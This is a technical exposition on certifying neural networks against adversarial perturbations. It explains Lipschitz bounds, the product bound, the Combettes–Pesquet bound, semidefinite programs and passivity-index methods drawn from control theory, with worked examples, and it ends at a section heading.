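# Certifying the adversarial robustness of neural networks: end-to-end and layer-by-layer bounds

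## What a robustness certificate proves and the mathematics it uses

A robustness certificate for a neural network is a proof that no change of the input below a stated size can change the output by more than a stated amount. For a classifier, the certificate usually gives a radius around one input within which every input gets the same class. Interest in such proofs grew out of the discovery that changes too small for a person to notice can change a trained network's answer. The methods for computing certificates come partly from machine learning and partly from control theory, the study of systems that evolve over time and respond to outside inputs.

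### Attacks, defences and proofs

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a network err. For example, an altered image looks the same to a person, but the network assigns it to a different class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) traces the discovery to two groups working independently. Biggio and colleagues showed that malicious changes to an input can get past support vector machines and neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". As a first explanation, they treated the network as a chain of operations, bounded how much the chain could amplify a disturbance, and found that the bounds were very large.

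Adversarial perturbations are easy to compute but rarely arise by chance, so a network can do well on noisy test images and still fail against an attacker. The best-known defence, adversarial training, searches for the most damaging perturbation around each training example and trains the network to resist it. Because the search is approximate, training reduces only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the true worst case may be higher. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers repeatedly propose a defence and show that it withstands the known attacks, only for stronger or merely better-tuned attacks to weaken it. Surviving an attack shows only that one search failed, whereas a certificate covers every perturbation below the stated size, including those that no existing attack would find.

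A heavily trained network may be robust even though nobody can prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, because a closed formula gives the distance from an input to its decision boundary, but that distance may be so small that the classifier is not robust. A certificate also proves only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network classifies a handwritten 4 as a 9, the certificate guarantees that it will classify every input in the neighbourhood as a 9. Researchers therefore usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the network's prediction is both correct and certified at a chosen radius.

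There are several ways to prove robustness. Complete verification encodes the network and the allowed perturbations as constraints and passes them to a solver, which either proves robustness or returns a counterexample. For networks with the common ReLU activation, max(0, v), this problem is NP-complete. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote, and its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. A certificate based on the Lipschitz constant is deterministic, and once the constant or a bound on it is known, certifying an input takes one ordinary evaluation of the network.

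### The certified radius

Write |v| for the Euclidean length of a vector v. A function f is L-Lipschitz if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L |x − x′| for every pair of inputs x and x′.

The smallest L with this property is the Lipschitz constant of f. A Lipschitz bound is a proven upper bound on that constant.

Suppose f assigns one score to each class and the classifier picks the class i with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. Now perturb the input by δ, and let d = f(x + δ) − f(x) be the resulting change in the scores. Class j can overtake class i only if d_j − d_i is at least as large as the margin. That difference is the inner product of d with a vector that has 1 in position j, −1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Such a vector has length √2, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives d_j − d_i ≤ √2 |d| ≤ √2 L |δ|. No class can overtake i as long as

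|δ| < margin / (√2 L),

and the right-hand side is the certified radius. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, prove the same formula geometrically. The score vectors for which class i wins form a polyhedron, the current scores lie at distance margin/√2 from its nearest face, and a perturbation of length |δ| moves them by at most L|δ|.

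If a network's top two scores for a handwritten digit are 3.1 and 1.7 and its Lipschitz bound is 10, the margin is 1.4 and the certified radius is 1.4 / (1.414 × 10), or about 0.099. If a better method proves a bound of 5 for the same network, the radius doubles to 0.198. On an image of 28 × 28 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, a perturbation of length 0.099 spread evenly over all pixels changes each by 0.0035, a little less than one step on the usual 0 to 255 grey scale. At a radius of 0.198, each pixel can change by almost two steps.

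The radius depends on the ratio of the margin to L. Multiplying all scores by ten also multiplies both the margin and L by ten, which leaves the radius unchanged, so a large margin doesn't establish robustness without a bound on L. An overestimate of L gives a radius that is too small but still valid, whereas an underestimate can give a false guarantee. A certificate therefore can't rely on an L estimated from the steepest slopes in a sample of inputs, because the sample may miss the steepest slope overall.

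### Network notation and the spectral norm

A feedforward network with N layers transforms the input x through a sequence of hidden states z_i:

z_0 = x

z_i = φ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i) for i = 1, …, N − 1

f(x) = W_N z_{N−1} + b_N

Here W_i is the weight matrix of layer i, b_i is its bias vector, and φ applies a nonlinear activation function such as ReLU to each entry. The notation also covers convolutional layers, because a convolution is multiplication by a matrix with a repeating structure (Aquino, Rahnama and colleagues, 2022, *Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks in Neural Networks Using Incremental Dissipativity*). The notation does not cover the standard attention layer of transformers, which has no finite Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs.

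Robustness concerns pairs of inputs, so we work with the differences between them at each layer. Let Δz_i be the difference between the two inputs' hidden states at layer i, and let v_i = W_i z_{i−1} + b_i be the vector that enters the activation function. The biases cancel when we subtract one input's v_i from the other's, so the difference is Δv_i = W_i Δz_{i−1}.

The spectral norm ‖W‖ of a matrix W is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 has spectral norm 3, because it triples the vector (1, 0) and stretches no vector by more. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix. If a network's activations are 1-Lipschitz, multiplying these norms over all layers gives the simplest Lipschitz bound for the network, called the product bound.

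### Why methods compete on upper bounds

The exact Lipschitz constant of a whole network is generally infeasible to compute. A ReLU network is linear within any region of inputs where no neuron switches on or off. With one hidden layer, its derivative there is W_2 D W_1, where D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that marks the active neurons. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of this product over all patterns D that occur, and a layer of 100 neurons allows up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that deciding whether the constant of such a network lies below a given number is NP-hard. Their proof turns a problem already known to be hard, minimising a concave quadratic function over a hypercube, into this question about W_1 and W_2.

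*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extended the hardness result from the Euclidean norm to every p-norm. It also showed that keeping the number of inputs small helps little, because under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture of complexity theory, no algorithm does essentially better than listing the network's linear regions one by one. For networks with three or more layers, approximating the Lipschitz constant within any fixed factor is also NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate within, say, ten times the true value on every network. For the 1-norm and the ∞-norm, *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves a stronger result under the exponential time hypothesis. The factor a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee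 must grow almost in proportion to the size of the network's description.

Restricting the network to convex functions helps only partly. Froese and colleagues found that the 1-norm Lipschitz constant of an input convex network can be computed in polynomial time, but *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) shows that the Euclidean constant is hard to compute. Exact algorithms are still useful for small networks and as a reference for measuring faster methods, and *ExLipBaB* (2026) develops one for piecewise linear networks for both uses.

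These worst-case results imply that no efficient method can give good bounds on all networks, but they leave open the possibility of good bounds for trained networks. A bound's conservatism is how far it lies above the true constant. The methods are designed to keep this gap small with an acceptable amount of computation.

### Replacing the activation function by an inequality

Most of the stronger methods start by discarding the exact shape of the activation function and keeping one fact about it. An activation function φ is slope-restricted on the interval [α, β] if the straight line between any two points on its graph has a slope between α and β. In terms of the difference Δv between two inputs of a neuron and the difference Δz between its outputs, this means

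(Δz − αΔv)(βΔv − Δz) ≥ 0.

For ReLU, α = 0 and β = 1, so the condition becomes Δz(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0. ReLU maps the inputs 2 and −1 to 2 and 0, so Δv = 3 and Δz = 2, and the left side is 2 · (3 − 2) = 2. A function that doubles its input would violate the condition, because for the same inputs the left side would be 6 · (3 − 6) = −18.

The inequality is quadratic in the differences, so it suits the matrix methods described below. Any bound that follows from it holds for every function with slopes between 0 and 1, including tanh and ReLU. However, the inequality contains only the difference between the inputs, not their values, and when applied to each neuron separately, it does not capture which neurons can be active together.

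The slope interval should also be as narrow as the activation allows. Earlier papers, including work by Fazlyab and colleagues, bounded the sigmoid's slope between 0 and 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that its steepest slope is 1/4. The wider interval is valid but gives looser bounds than necessary.

### Linear matrix inequalities and semidefinite programs

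A symmetric matrix Q is positive semidefinite, written Q ⪰ 0, if uᵀQu ≥ 0 for every vector u. A linear matrix inequality (LMI) is a constraint that a matrix be positive or negative semidefinite, where the matrix's entries depend linearly on unknowns. For example, the matrix with rows (t, 1) and (1, t) has eigenvalues t + 1 and t − 1, so it is positive semidefinite exactly when t ≥ 1.

A semidefinite program (SDP) minimises a linear function of the unknowns subject to linear matrix inequalities. For example, minimising ρ subject to ρI − WᵀW ⪰ 0 gives the square of the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer with weight matrix W. If W is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, the minimum is ρ = 9 and the Lipschitz constant is 3. The constraint means that |WΔx|² ≤ ρ|Δx|² for every difference Δx between two inputs, so one condition on a matrix replaces infinitely many conditions on pairs of inputs. Semidefinite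 programs are convex, and standard solvers find their global minimum.

A nonlinear example needs the slope inequality as well. Take the network f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x), with one input and one neuron. Here Δv = 2Δx and Δy = 3Δz, and the aim is to find the smallest ρ for which ρΔx² − 9Δz² ≥ 0 holds for every pair of inputs. Treating Δx and Δz as unrelated would make this hopeless, since Δz could then be arbitrarily large. The remedy is to subtract a nonnegative multiple of the slope inequality and to ask that the result still be nonnegative:

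ρΔx² − 9Δz² − 2λ Δz(2Δx − Δz) ≥ 0 for all numbers Δx and Δz.

For any pair that the real neuron can produce, the subtracted term is nonnegative, so ρΔx² − 9Δz² must also be nonnegative. The weight λ ≥ 0 is the neuron's multiplier. The condition is equivalent to the matrix with rows (ρ, −2λ) and (−2λ, 2λ − 9) being positive semidefinite. Since ρ and λ enter the matrix linearly, minimising ρ is a semidefinite program. Its solution is λ = 9 and ρ = 36, which gives a Lipschitz bound of √36 = 6. This bound is exact because f has slope 6 for positive x. Networks with many neurons have one multiplier per neuron or per layer, and the resulting bound is generally not exact.

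### Dissipativity

Control theorists used inequalities of this kind long before anyone applied them to neural networks. Jan Willems introduced dissipativity in 1972 for systems with an internal state, an input u and an output y. As *Dissipativity, reciprocity and passive network synthesis* (2021) recounts, his definition uses a supply rate, which is a function of input and output, and a storage function, which assigns a nonnegative number to each internal state. A system is dissipative if, over any period of time, its storage grows by no more than the total supply. *Cyclo-dissipativity revisited* (2020) interprets this physically. The supply rate is the power flowing in, the storage function is the energy inside, and the inequality means that the system cannot create energy.

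In discrete time the condition applies to each step. In the form that *From time series to dissipativity of linear systems with dynamic supply rates* (2026) uses, a storage function V must satisfy

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) ≤ s(u(t), y(t)),

where s is the supply rate. The choice s = γ²|u|² − |y|² limits the gain, meaning the factor by which the system can amplify the energy of its input. Consider a system with state update x(t+1) = x(t)/2 + u(t) and output y(t) = x(t). With V(x) = 2x² and γ = 2, the right side of the inequality exceeds the left by ½(x − 2u)², which is never negative, so the system satisfies it. Adding the inequalities over all time steps shows that a system starting from x = 0 never produces an output with more than twice the length of the input signal.

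Willems's original definition measures deviations from one equilibrium, which is too weak for adversarial perturbations. The function f(x) = x · sin(100x) satisfies |f(x)| ≤ |x|, so its gain relative to zero is 1, yet its slope reaches about 100 near x = 1. *On the incremental form of dissipativity* (Sepulchre, Chaffey and Forni, 2022) gives an electrical example, a nonlinear resistor that can absorb power at every voltage and still behave as a negative resistance for small changes around some operating point. Incremental dissipativity removes the problem by replacing states, inputs and outputs with differences between two trajectories. The Lipschitz constant is incremental in this sense. The paper also explains that applications nearly always use a quadratic storage function ΔxᵀPΔx with a fixed matrix P because it leads to linear matrix inequalities, even though it is a restriction for nonlinear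 systems.

### A layer as a time step

A feedforward network computes z_1 from z_0, then z_2 from z_1, much as a discrete-time system computes its next state from its present one. In *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) treat layer k as the dynamics at time k. They caution that a physical system keeps the same kind of state throughout, whereas a network's hidden states usually differ in dimension from layer to layer, and its layers may be entirely different kinds of map.

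Dissipativity applies to a network in two ways. The simpler way looks only at what goes in and what comes out. A layer, or a whole network, has no memory between one input and the next, so the storage term drops out and the condition becomes s(Δx, Δy) ≥ 0 for every pair of inputs. Aquino and colleagues work with this version and a general quadratic supply rate. With

s(Δx, Δy) = L²|Δx|² − |Δy|²

the condition states that |Δy| ≤ L|Δx|, which is the Lipschitz inequality. Other supply rates constrain how the output difference is aligned with the input difference as well as its length.

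The layer-by-layer alternative tracks the difference between two inputs through the network, using a storage function to measure it at each layer. Layers after the first receive no external input, so the storage function must not increase from one layer to the next. If it starts at L²|Δx|² and ends at |Δy|² or more, where Δx and Δy are the input and output differences, then |Δy| ≤ L|Δx|, so L is a Lipschitz bound for the network.

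Certification methods differ in what each layer passes on to the next and in when they fix these quantities. A layer can pass on a single number, its Lipschitz constant, which limits the length of a difference but gives no information about its direction. It can pass on two numbers, the passivity indices ν and δ, which describe a range of allowed responses. Or it can pass on a matrix, which limits differences more tightly in some directions than in others. Some methods finish each layer's certificate before starting the next. Others choose all the quantities jointly, in one semidefinite program for the whole network, which can accept a worse value at one layer to get a better bound at the output.

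## Multiplying Lipschitz constants layer by layer

The product bound follows from two facts about the difference between two inputs as it passes through the network. The weight matrix of layer i lengthens the difference by a factor of at most ‖W_i‖, and an activation function with slopes between 0 and 1 cannot enlarge any of its entries. Applying both facts at every layer gives

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖W_N‖ · … · ‖W_2‖ · ‖W_1‖ · |x − x′|.

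Each layer passes on only the factor by which the difference may have grown so far.

### Computing the norms

The main computation is finding the spectral norm of each weight matrix. A full singular value decomposition takes time proportional to the cube of the layer's width, so most people use power iteration instead. It starts from a random vector v and repeatedly replaces v with WᵀWv, rescaled to length 1. Each step strengthens the part of v that lies along the direction W stretches most, so |Wv| converges to ‖W‖. According to Luo and colleagues, the error after T steps shrinks like (σ_2/σ_1)^T, where σ_1 and σ_2 are the two largest singular values. If σ_2 is 90% of σ_1, fifty steps reduce this factor to about 0.005.

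For a convolution, the matrix W can be too large to write down. Scaman and Virmaux note that WᵀWv is the gradient of ½|g(v) − g(0)|² at v, where g is the layer's affine map. Ordinary deep learning software computes that gradient without forming W.

Power iteration approaches the norm from below, because |Wv| ≤ ‖W‖ for every v of length 1. Stopping early therefore slightly underestimates the norm, so a strict certificate must include an allowance for the remaining error.

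### Two sources of looseness

The product bound is exact only if the worst case at one layer produces the worst case at the next. W_1's longest output must pass through the activation function without shrinking and arrive in the direction that W_2 stretches most. Either the matrices or the activation function can prevent this.

A two-layer network with two neurons shows the first kind of failure. Let

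W_1 = diag(2, 0.5), W_2 = diag(0.5, 2),

with ReLU between them and no biases. Both matrices have spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. But W_1 doubles the first coordinate, which W_2 then halves, and the second coordinate is halved first and doubled afterwards. The network computes (ReLU(x_1), ReLU(x_2)), and its Lipschitz constant is 1.

Combining the two layers' constants differently would not give a smaller valid bound. Suppose we know the second layer's matrix, W_2, but know only the Lipschitz constant of the first layer, which is 2. The first layer could then be diag(0.5, 2), which has the same constant. Followed by ReLU and W_2, that layer gives 4 · ReLU(x_2) in the second coordinate, so the network's constant is 4. A valid rule that uses only this information must therefore return at least 4 for both networks. Proving a smaller bound requires information about which directions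 the first layer stretches.

The bound also depends on how the weights are scaled across layers. ReLU satisfies ReLU(cv) = c · ReLU(v) for every c > 0, so we can halve the weights going into the first hidden neuron and double those coming out of it, and do the reverse for the second neuron. Both matrices become the identity. The network computes the same function, but its product bound drops from 4 to 1. Finding such a rescaling requires looking at both layers together.

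The activation function makes the product bound loose for the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which has one input and two hidden neurons. Its weight matrices are the column W_1 = (1, −1) and the row W_2 = (1, −1), each with norm √2, so the bound is 2. The matrices are perfectly aligned, because the output of W_1 points along the direction W_2 stretches most. But no input activates both neurons at once, and the function reduces to f(x) = x, which has Lipschitz constant 1.

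Scaman and Virmaux estimated how far the product bound exceeds the true Lipschitz constant in an idealised wide network, where each matrix stretches one direction far more than all others and these directions are random and independent from layer to layer. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so without activation functions the true constant would be a tiny fraction of the bound. ReLU can restore some of the alignment by switching off the neurons at which the two vectors have opposite signs, but even the best choice of neurons leaves a factor of only about 1/π per activation layer. The product bound is therefore too large by a factor of about π or more for every activation layer, or roughly 100 for a network with five weight matrices. Trained networks do not meet these assumptions, so π is only a guide for them.

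### How the error grows with depth

Since the bound is a product, errors at successive layers multiply. Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks of different depths, with 20 neurons per layer, on a synthetic function of two variables. With only two inputs, a grid search estimates the steepest slope quite accurately, though it can fall slightly short of the maximum. The table compares this estimate with the product bound and with SeqLip, their refinement of the product bound.

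| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search | Product bound ÷ grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The steepest slope found hardly changes between four and seven layers, while the product bound grows ninefold. At all four depths, the bound exceeds the steepest slope found by a geometric average factor of 1.7 to 2.2 per activation layer. That is less than π, but enough to make the ten-layer bound useless.

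SeqLip treats neighbouring matrices in pairs. It uses the singular value decomposition to split each inner matrix between its two neighbours, then searches for the activation slopes that maximise each pair's norm. This recovers part of the lost alignment and gives the exact value, 1, for the diagonal example. At ten layers, its result is still 144 times the grid-search value. On larger layers the search is only approximate, so the result may be too low to serve as a certificate.

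For AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, Scaman and Virmaux computed a product bound of 3.62 × 10⁷. With a margin of 1.4 between the top two scores, the certified radius would be about 3 × 10⁻⁸, far less than one brightness step in a single pixel. They could not tell how much the bound overestimates AlexNet's true constant, which is unknown. Training a network to keep every spectral norm at or below 1 keeps the product bound at or below 1 at any depth.

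### The Combettes–Pesquet bound

A better bound is possible if the certificate uses more about the activation function than its Lipschitz constant. Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, start from the fact that ReLU is half linear:

ReLU(v) = ½v + ½|v|.

A function φ is called α-averaged if φ(v) = (1 − α)v + αQ(v) for some 1-Lipschitz function Q. ReLU is ½-averaged, with Q(v) = |v|. Every other activation function with slopes between 0 and 1 is also ½-averaged, because Q(v) = 2φ(v) − v then has slopes between −1 and 1.

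In a two-layer network, the difference between two outputs splits accordingly into two parts. The linear part is ½W_2W_1Δx, and its length is at most ½‖W_2W_1‖ |Δx|. For the other part, all we know is that Q does not lengthen differences, so the norms have to be multiplied as before. Adding the two gives the Lipschitz bound

θ_2 = ½(‖W_2W_1‖ + ‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖).

In the diagonal example, W_2W_1 is the identity matrix, so θ_2 = ½(1 + 4) = 2.5. This is well below 4 but above the true value of 1.

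With three layers there are two activation functions to split, which gives four terms:

θ_3 = ¼(‖W_3W_2W_1‖ + ‖W_3W_2‖ ‖W_1‖ + ‖W_3‖ ‖W_2W_1‖ + ‖W_3‖ ‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖).

For each activation function, a term either multiplies the matrices on its two sides inside one norm or takes their norms separately. The norm of a product of matrices never exceeds the product of their norms, so no term is larger than the product bound, and neither is their average. By the same reasoning, the average is at least ‖W_3W_2W_1‖, the Lipschitz constant of the network with its activation functions removed.

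Fazlyab and colleagues, who call the Combettes–Pesquet method CPLip, treat that last quantity as a lower limit on the true Lipschitz constant. This is not always correct for ReLU networks. For f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the product W_2W_1 is 2, but the true constant is 1. The quantity is still a lower limit on any bound that must hold for all activation functions with slopes between 0 and 1, since the identity function is one of them.

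Combettes and Pesquet tested the three-layer formula on 1,000 sets of random weight matrices, for networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 neurons, and 3 outputs. θ_3 averaged 67% of the product bound, with a best case of 51%. They also computed a sharper bound, the largest norm of W_3D_2W_2D_1W_1 over all diagonal matrices D_1 and D_2 with diagonal entries 0 or 1. It averaged 45% of the product bound, with a best case of 24%. In the diagonal example, this sharper bound equals the true constant.

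Their second example is a two-layer network that applies tanh in a rotated coordinate system. The product bound is 66.29, θ_2 is 60.50, and the sharper method gives 59.54. One pair of inputs produces a measured amplification of 58.18, so θ_2 is at most 4% too high.

The improvement is limited because one of the terms in the average is always the product bound. With N layers, θ_N therefore cannot fall below the product bound divided by 2^(N−1). For Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network, whose product bound is 19,248, the lowest possible value is 37.6, more than twice what their grid search found.

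### The cost of combining matrices

Fazlyab and colleagues describe the cost of CPLip as exponential in the number of layers. That is true if one writes out the whole sum, which has 2^(N−1) terms: 512 for ten layers and over 500 trillion for fifty. But the same norms keep recurring, and Combettes and Pesquet also give a recursion that avoids the repetition. It groups the terms by the last activation function that keeps its neighbours apart. Everything before that point adds up to the bound for a shorter network, which the recursion has already computed. With α = ½ and θ_1 = ‖W_1‖, the three-layer case becomes

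θ_3 = ¼‖W_3W_2W_1‖ + ¼θ_1‖W_3W_2‖ + ½θ_2‖W_3‖.

The calculation needs one norm for each run of consecutive layers, N(N + 1)/2 in all, or 1,275 for fifty layers. So computing the bound takes exponential time only if the sum is evaluated term by term. A direct search for the sharper bound, however, has to try every on-off pattern of the hidden neurons, and even the small random networks above, with 16 hidden neurons, have 65,536 patterns.

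### What plain multiplication is still good for

Computing CPLip requires the full weight matrices, because a layer's norm does not capture how the layer combines with its neighbours. CPLip also assumes a chain in which linear maps alternate with activation functions, and Combettes and Pesquet leave more general network structures to future work.

Multiplication works for any chain of layers with known Lipschitz constants. Luo and colleagues collect the rules for parts that are not simple chains. If two branches are added, their constants add. If their outputs are stacked into one vector, the combined constant is at most the square root of the sum of the squares. A residual block, which adds its input x to a correction φ(x), has a constant of at most 1 plus that of φ. Scaman and Virmaux automated these calculations in AutoLip, which works through a network's computation graph one operation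 at a time. The resulting bounds can still be loose. For example, twenty residual blocks whose corrections each have constant 1 get a bound of 2²⁰, about a million, even if the corrections partly cancel the inputs they are added to.

Multiplication also makes the bound easy to update. If an engineer replaces a layer of norm 3 with one of norm 2, the network's bound falls by a third, and the other layers don't need to be re-examined. With CPLip, replacing the fifth of ten layers means recomputing 30 of the 55 norms.

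The factors can also be bounds on groups of layers. Fazlyab and colleagues divided a network with 100 hidden layers into sub-networks of six, bounded each with a semidefinite program and multiplied the results. The sub-networks share no weights, so the programs can run in parallel, and if one sub-network changes, only its program has to be solved again. Each program can account for how the layers in its sub-network line up, but it returns only a single number, so information about direction is lost between sub-networks, as it is between layers in the product bound.

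## Combining layers through sector bounds and passivity indices

With two numbers per layer instead of one, a certificate can limit the direction of the output difference as well as its length. Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff first tried to build a certificate from such pairs in *Connecting Lyapunov Control Theory to Adversarial Attacks* (2019), and extended the work in *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Aquino and colleagues also combine the pairs, using rules that control theorists developed for systems connected in series, and present their version as a generalisation of Lipschitz bounds. The supply rate does generalise the Lipschitz inequality, but the second number never gives a smaller Lipschitz bound for the network than multiplying the layers' Lipschitz bounds does.

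### From a supply rate to a sector

The certificate starts from a general quadratic supply rate,

s(Δx, Δy) = ΔyᵀQΔy + 2ΔxᵀSΔy + ΔxᵀRΔx,

where the designer picks the matrices Q, S and R. A layer is incrementally (Q, S, R)-dissipative if s ≥ 0 for every pair of inputs. Setting Q = −I, S = 0 and R = L²I gives the Lipschitz inequality. Aquino and colleagues instead set Q = −δI, S = ½I and R = −νI, so the condition becomes

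ΔxᵀΔy − δ|Δy|² − ν|Δx|² ≥ 0.

The numbers δ and ν are the layer's passivity indices. If both are zero, the layer is passive, meaning the output difference never points more than 90° away from the input difference. A positive δ sets an upper limit on the size of the output difference relative to the input difference, and a positive ν sets a lower limit.

For a layer with one input and one output, write Δy = kΔx. The condition is then k − δk² − ν ≥ 0, and for δ > 0 it confines the slope k to the interval between

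(1 − √(1 − 4δν)) / (2δ) and (1 + √(1 − 4δν)) / (2δ).

This interval is the layer's sector. With δ = 1 and ν = 0 it is [0, 1], which fits a ReLU neuron with weight 1. Conversely, a sector from a to b has δ = 1/(a + b) and ν = ab/(a + b). For vectors, the condition places Δy inside a ball whose centre is Δx times the sector's midpoint and whose radius is |Δx| times half the sector's width. Every point in the ball is within b|Δx| of the origin, so the upper slope b is a Lipschitz bound.

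The two slopes always add to 1/δ. The Lipschitz inequality corresponds to the sector [−L, L], whose slopes add to zero, so no finite δ gives it exactly. Setting ν = −δL² and letting δ grow makes the sector approach [−L, L]. Aquino and colleagues are right that the general supply rate includes the Lipschitz condition, but the form they use to combine layers, with S = ½I, includes it only as a limit.

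### The matrix inequality for one layer

To prove that a layer Δy = φ-difference of WΔx has given indices, Aquino and colleagues use the slope inequality of each neuron with its own multiplier λ_j. Let Λ be the diagonal matrix of these multipliers, and for an activation with slopes between α and β let m = (α + β)/2 and p = αβ. The layer has indices δ and ν if some Λ makes the block matrix with rows

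(Λ − δI, ½I − mΛW) and (½I − mWᵀΛ, pWᵀΛW − νI)

positive semidefinite. Multiplying this matrix from both sides by the stacked vector (Δy, Δx) gives the supply rate plus the sum of the terms

λ_j (Δy_j² − 2mΔv_jΔy_j + pΔv_j²).

Each term is a slope inequality with its sign reversed, so a nonnegative total implies a nonnegative supply rate, as with the single neuron earlier.

For ReLU, m = ½ and p = 0. The lower right block is then −νI, so ν cannot be positive. Concretely, two different inputs can leave every neuron switched off, in which case Δy = 0 and the condition reduces to −ν|Δx|² ≥ 0. It can be zero only if ½I − ½ΛW vanishes, which requires W to be diagonal with positive entries, so ν is negative for practically every ReLU layer in a real network.

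The product ΔxᵀΔy pairs corresponding entries of the input and output, so it is defined only if the layer has as many outputs as inputs. Aquino and colleagues don't explain how to treat layers that change width, although their MNIST network turns 784 pixels into ten class scores. In their workshop paper, Rahnama and colleagues pad the shorter vector and the weight matrix with zeros.

Padding keeps the inequalities valid, but a layer with fewer outputs than inputs maps some nonzero Δx to zero, so its ν cannot be positive whatever its activation function. The pairing is also arbitrary, because hidden neurons have no natural order. For example, a ReLU layer with two inputs and an identity weight matrix has indices δ = 1 and ν = 0. Swapping its two neurons, and reordering the next layer's weights to match, leaves the network's function unchanged. But the first layer can now map the difference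 (1, 0) to (0, 1), for which the supply rate is 0 − 1 = −1, so it no longer has these indices, although its Lipschitz constant is unchanged.

### One small matrix for all layers

To combine N layers, let Δz_0 be the input difference, Δz_i the difference after layer i and Δz_N the output difference. Each layer satisfies

Δz_{i−1}ᵀΔz_i − δ_i|Δz_i|² − ν_i|Δz_{i−1}|² ≥ 0.

Adding these inequalities gives a nonnegative sum. The whole network has indices δ and ν if its own supply rate, Δz_0ᵀΔz_N − δ|Δz_N|² − ν|Δz_0|², is never smaller than this sum. Collecting the coefficients of the sum minus the network's supply rate gives a symmetric matrix A with N + 1 rows:

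- its diagonal is ν − ν_1, −δ_1 − ν_2, …, −δ_{N−1} − ν_N, δ − δ_N;
- the entries next to the diagonal are ½;
- the two far corners are −½, and all other entries are 0.

The certificate holds if A is negative semidefinite. A has one row for each Δz_i, regardless of layer width, so a network with ten layers needs only an 11 × 11 matrix.

The theorem as printed by Aquino and colleagues has −ν_2 + δ_1 where this derivation gives −ν_2 − δ_1. They take the result from *A Passivity Measure Of Systems In Cascade Based On Passivity Indices* (Yu and Antsaklis, 2010), which has the minus sign, as do Rahnama and colleagues. The misprint can make the theorem certify a false bound. Suppose the first layer multiplies its input by 1,000 and the second passes it on unchanged. The indices δ_1 = −10, ν_1 = 0, δ_2 = 1 and ν_2 = 0 correctly describe these layers. With the printed sign, the theorem would certify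 the network with δ = 0.5 and ν = −1, which implies a slope of at most 2.73, although the true slope is 1,000.

### Two ReLU layers with weight 1

Even with the correct sign, adding the inequalities as they stand gives poor bounds. Take two layers with one neuron each, z = ReLU(x) and y = ReLU(z). Each has indices δ = 1 and ν = 0, and the product bound is 1, which is exact. The condition on A reduces to

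(−ν − ¼)(¾ − δ) ≥ 1/16, with ν ≤ −¼ and δ ≤ ¾.

Among all pairs that satisfy this condition, the smallest upper slope is 1 + 2/√3, or about 2.155, at δ ≈ 0.634 and ν ≈ −0.789. The certified sector is [−0.577, 2.155], while the true slopes lie between 0 and 1.

The looseness comes from the weights. Multiplying a layer's inequality by a positive number leaves it valid, but changes how much it contributes to the sum. With a weight of 2 on each layer, the following identity holds:

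ΔxΔy − (3/2)Δy² + ½Δx² = 2(ΔxΔz − Δz²) + 2(ΔzΔy − Δy²) + ½(Δx − 2Δz + Δy)².

Every term on the right is nonnegative, so the left side is too. The left side is the supply rate for δ = 3/2 and ν = −½, whose sector, [−1/3, 1], now has the exact upper slope.

Depth makes the choice of weights matter more. For N such layers with weight 1, the best upper slope k solves

(N + 1)k² − (4N − 2)k − (N − 1) = 0.

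It is 3.68 for ten layers and approaches 4.24 as N grows. Giving every layer a weight of N returns it to exactly 1 at any depth.

Yu and Antsaklis, following earlier work by Arcak and Sontag, apply such weights to each subsystem's storage function in their results for layers that all have a positive δ or all have a positive ν. Their result for indices of any sign, which Aquino and colleagues adopt, has no weights. The method of building a guarantee from subsystem inequalities applies well beyond neural networks. Arcak, Meissen and Packard (2016), in *Networks of Dissipative Systems*, illustrate it with biological networks, vehicle fleets and Internet congestion control. For large systems, Meissen, Lessard and colleagues (2014), in *Compositional Performance Certification of Interconnected Systems using ADMM*, split one large optimisation problem into smaller ones and coordinate their solutions.

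No choice of weights removes the negative lower slope. Two passive maps on vectors can combine into one that isn't passive, even though two increasing functions of a single number always combine into an increasing function. For example, a rotation by 60° is passive, but two of them make a rotation by 120°, which is not. MathWorks' *Series Interconnection of Passive Systems* gives an example with two linear dynamical systems. For two layers with δ_1 = δ_2 = 1, the weighted result of Yu and Antsaklis certifies any ν below −1/8. If both layers rotate by 60° and halve the length, then ΔxᵀΔy = −|Δx|²/8, so no ν above −1/8 holds for all such pairs. The combined matrix doesn't depend on the layers' dimensions, so it has to allow for such rotations even when each layer has only one neuron.

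### Why the second number does not lower the Lipschitz bound

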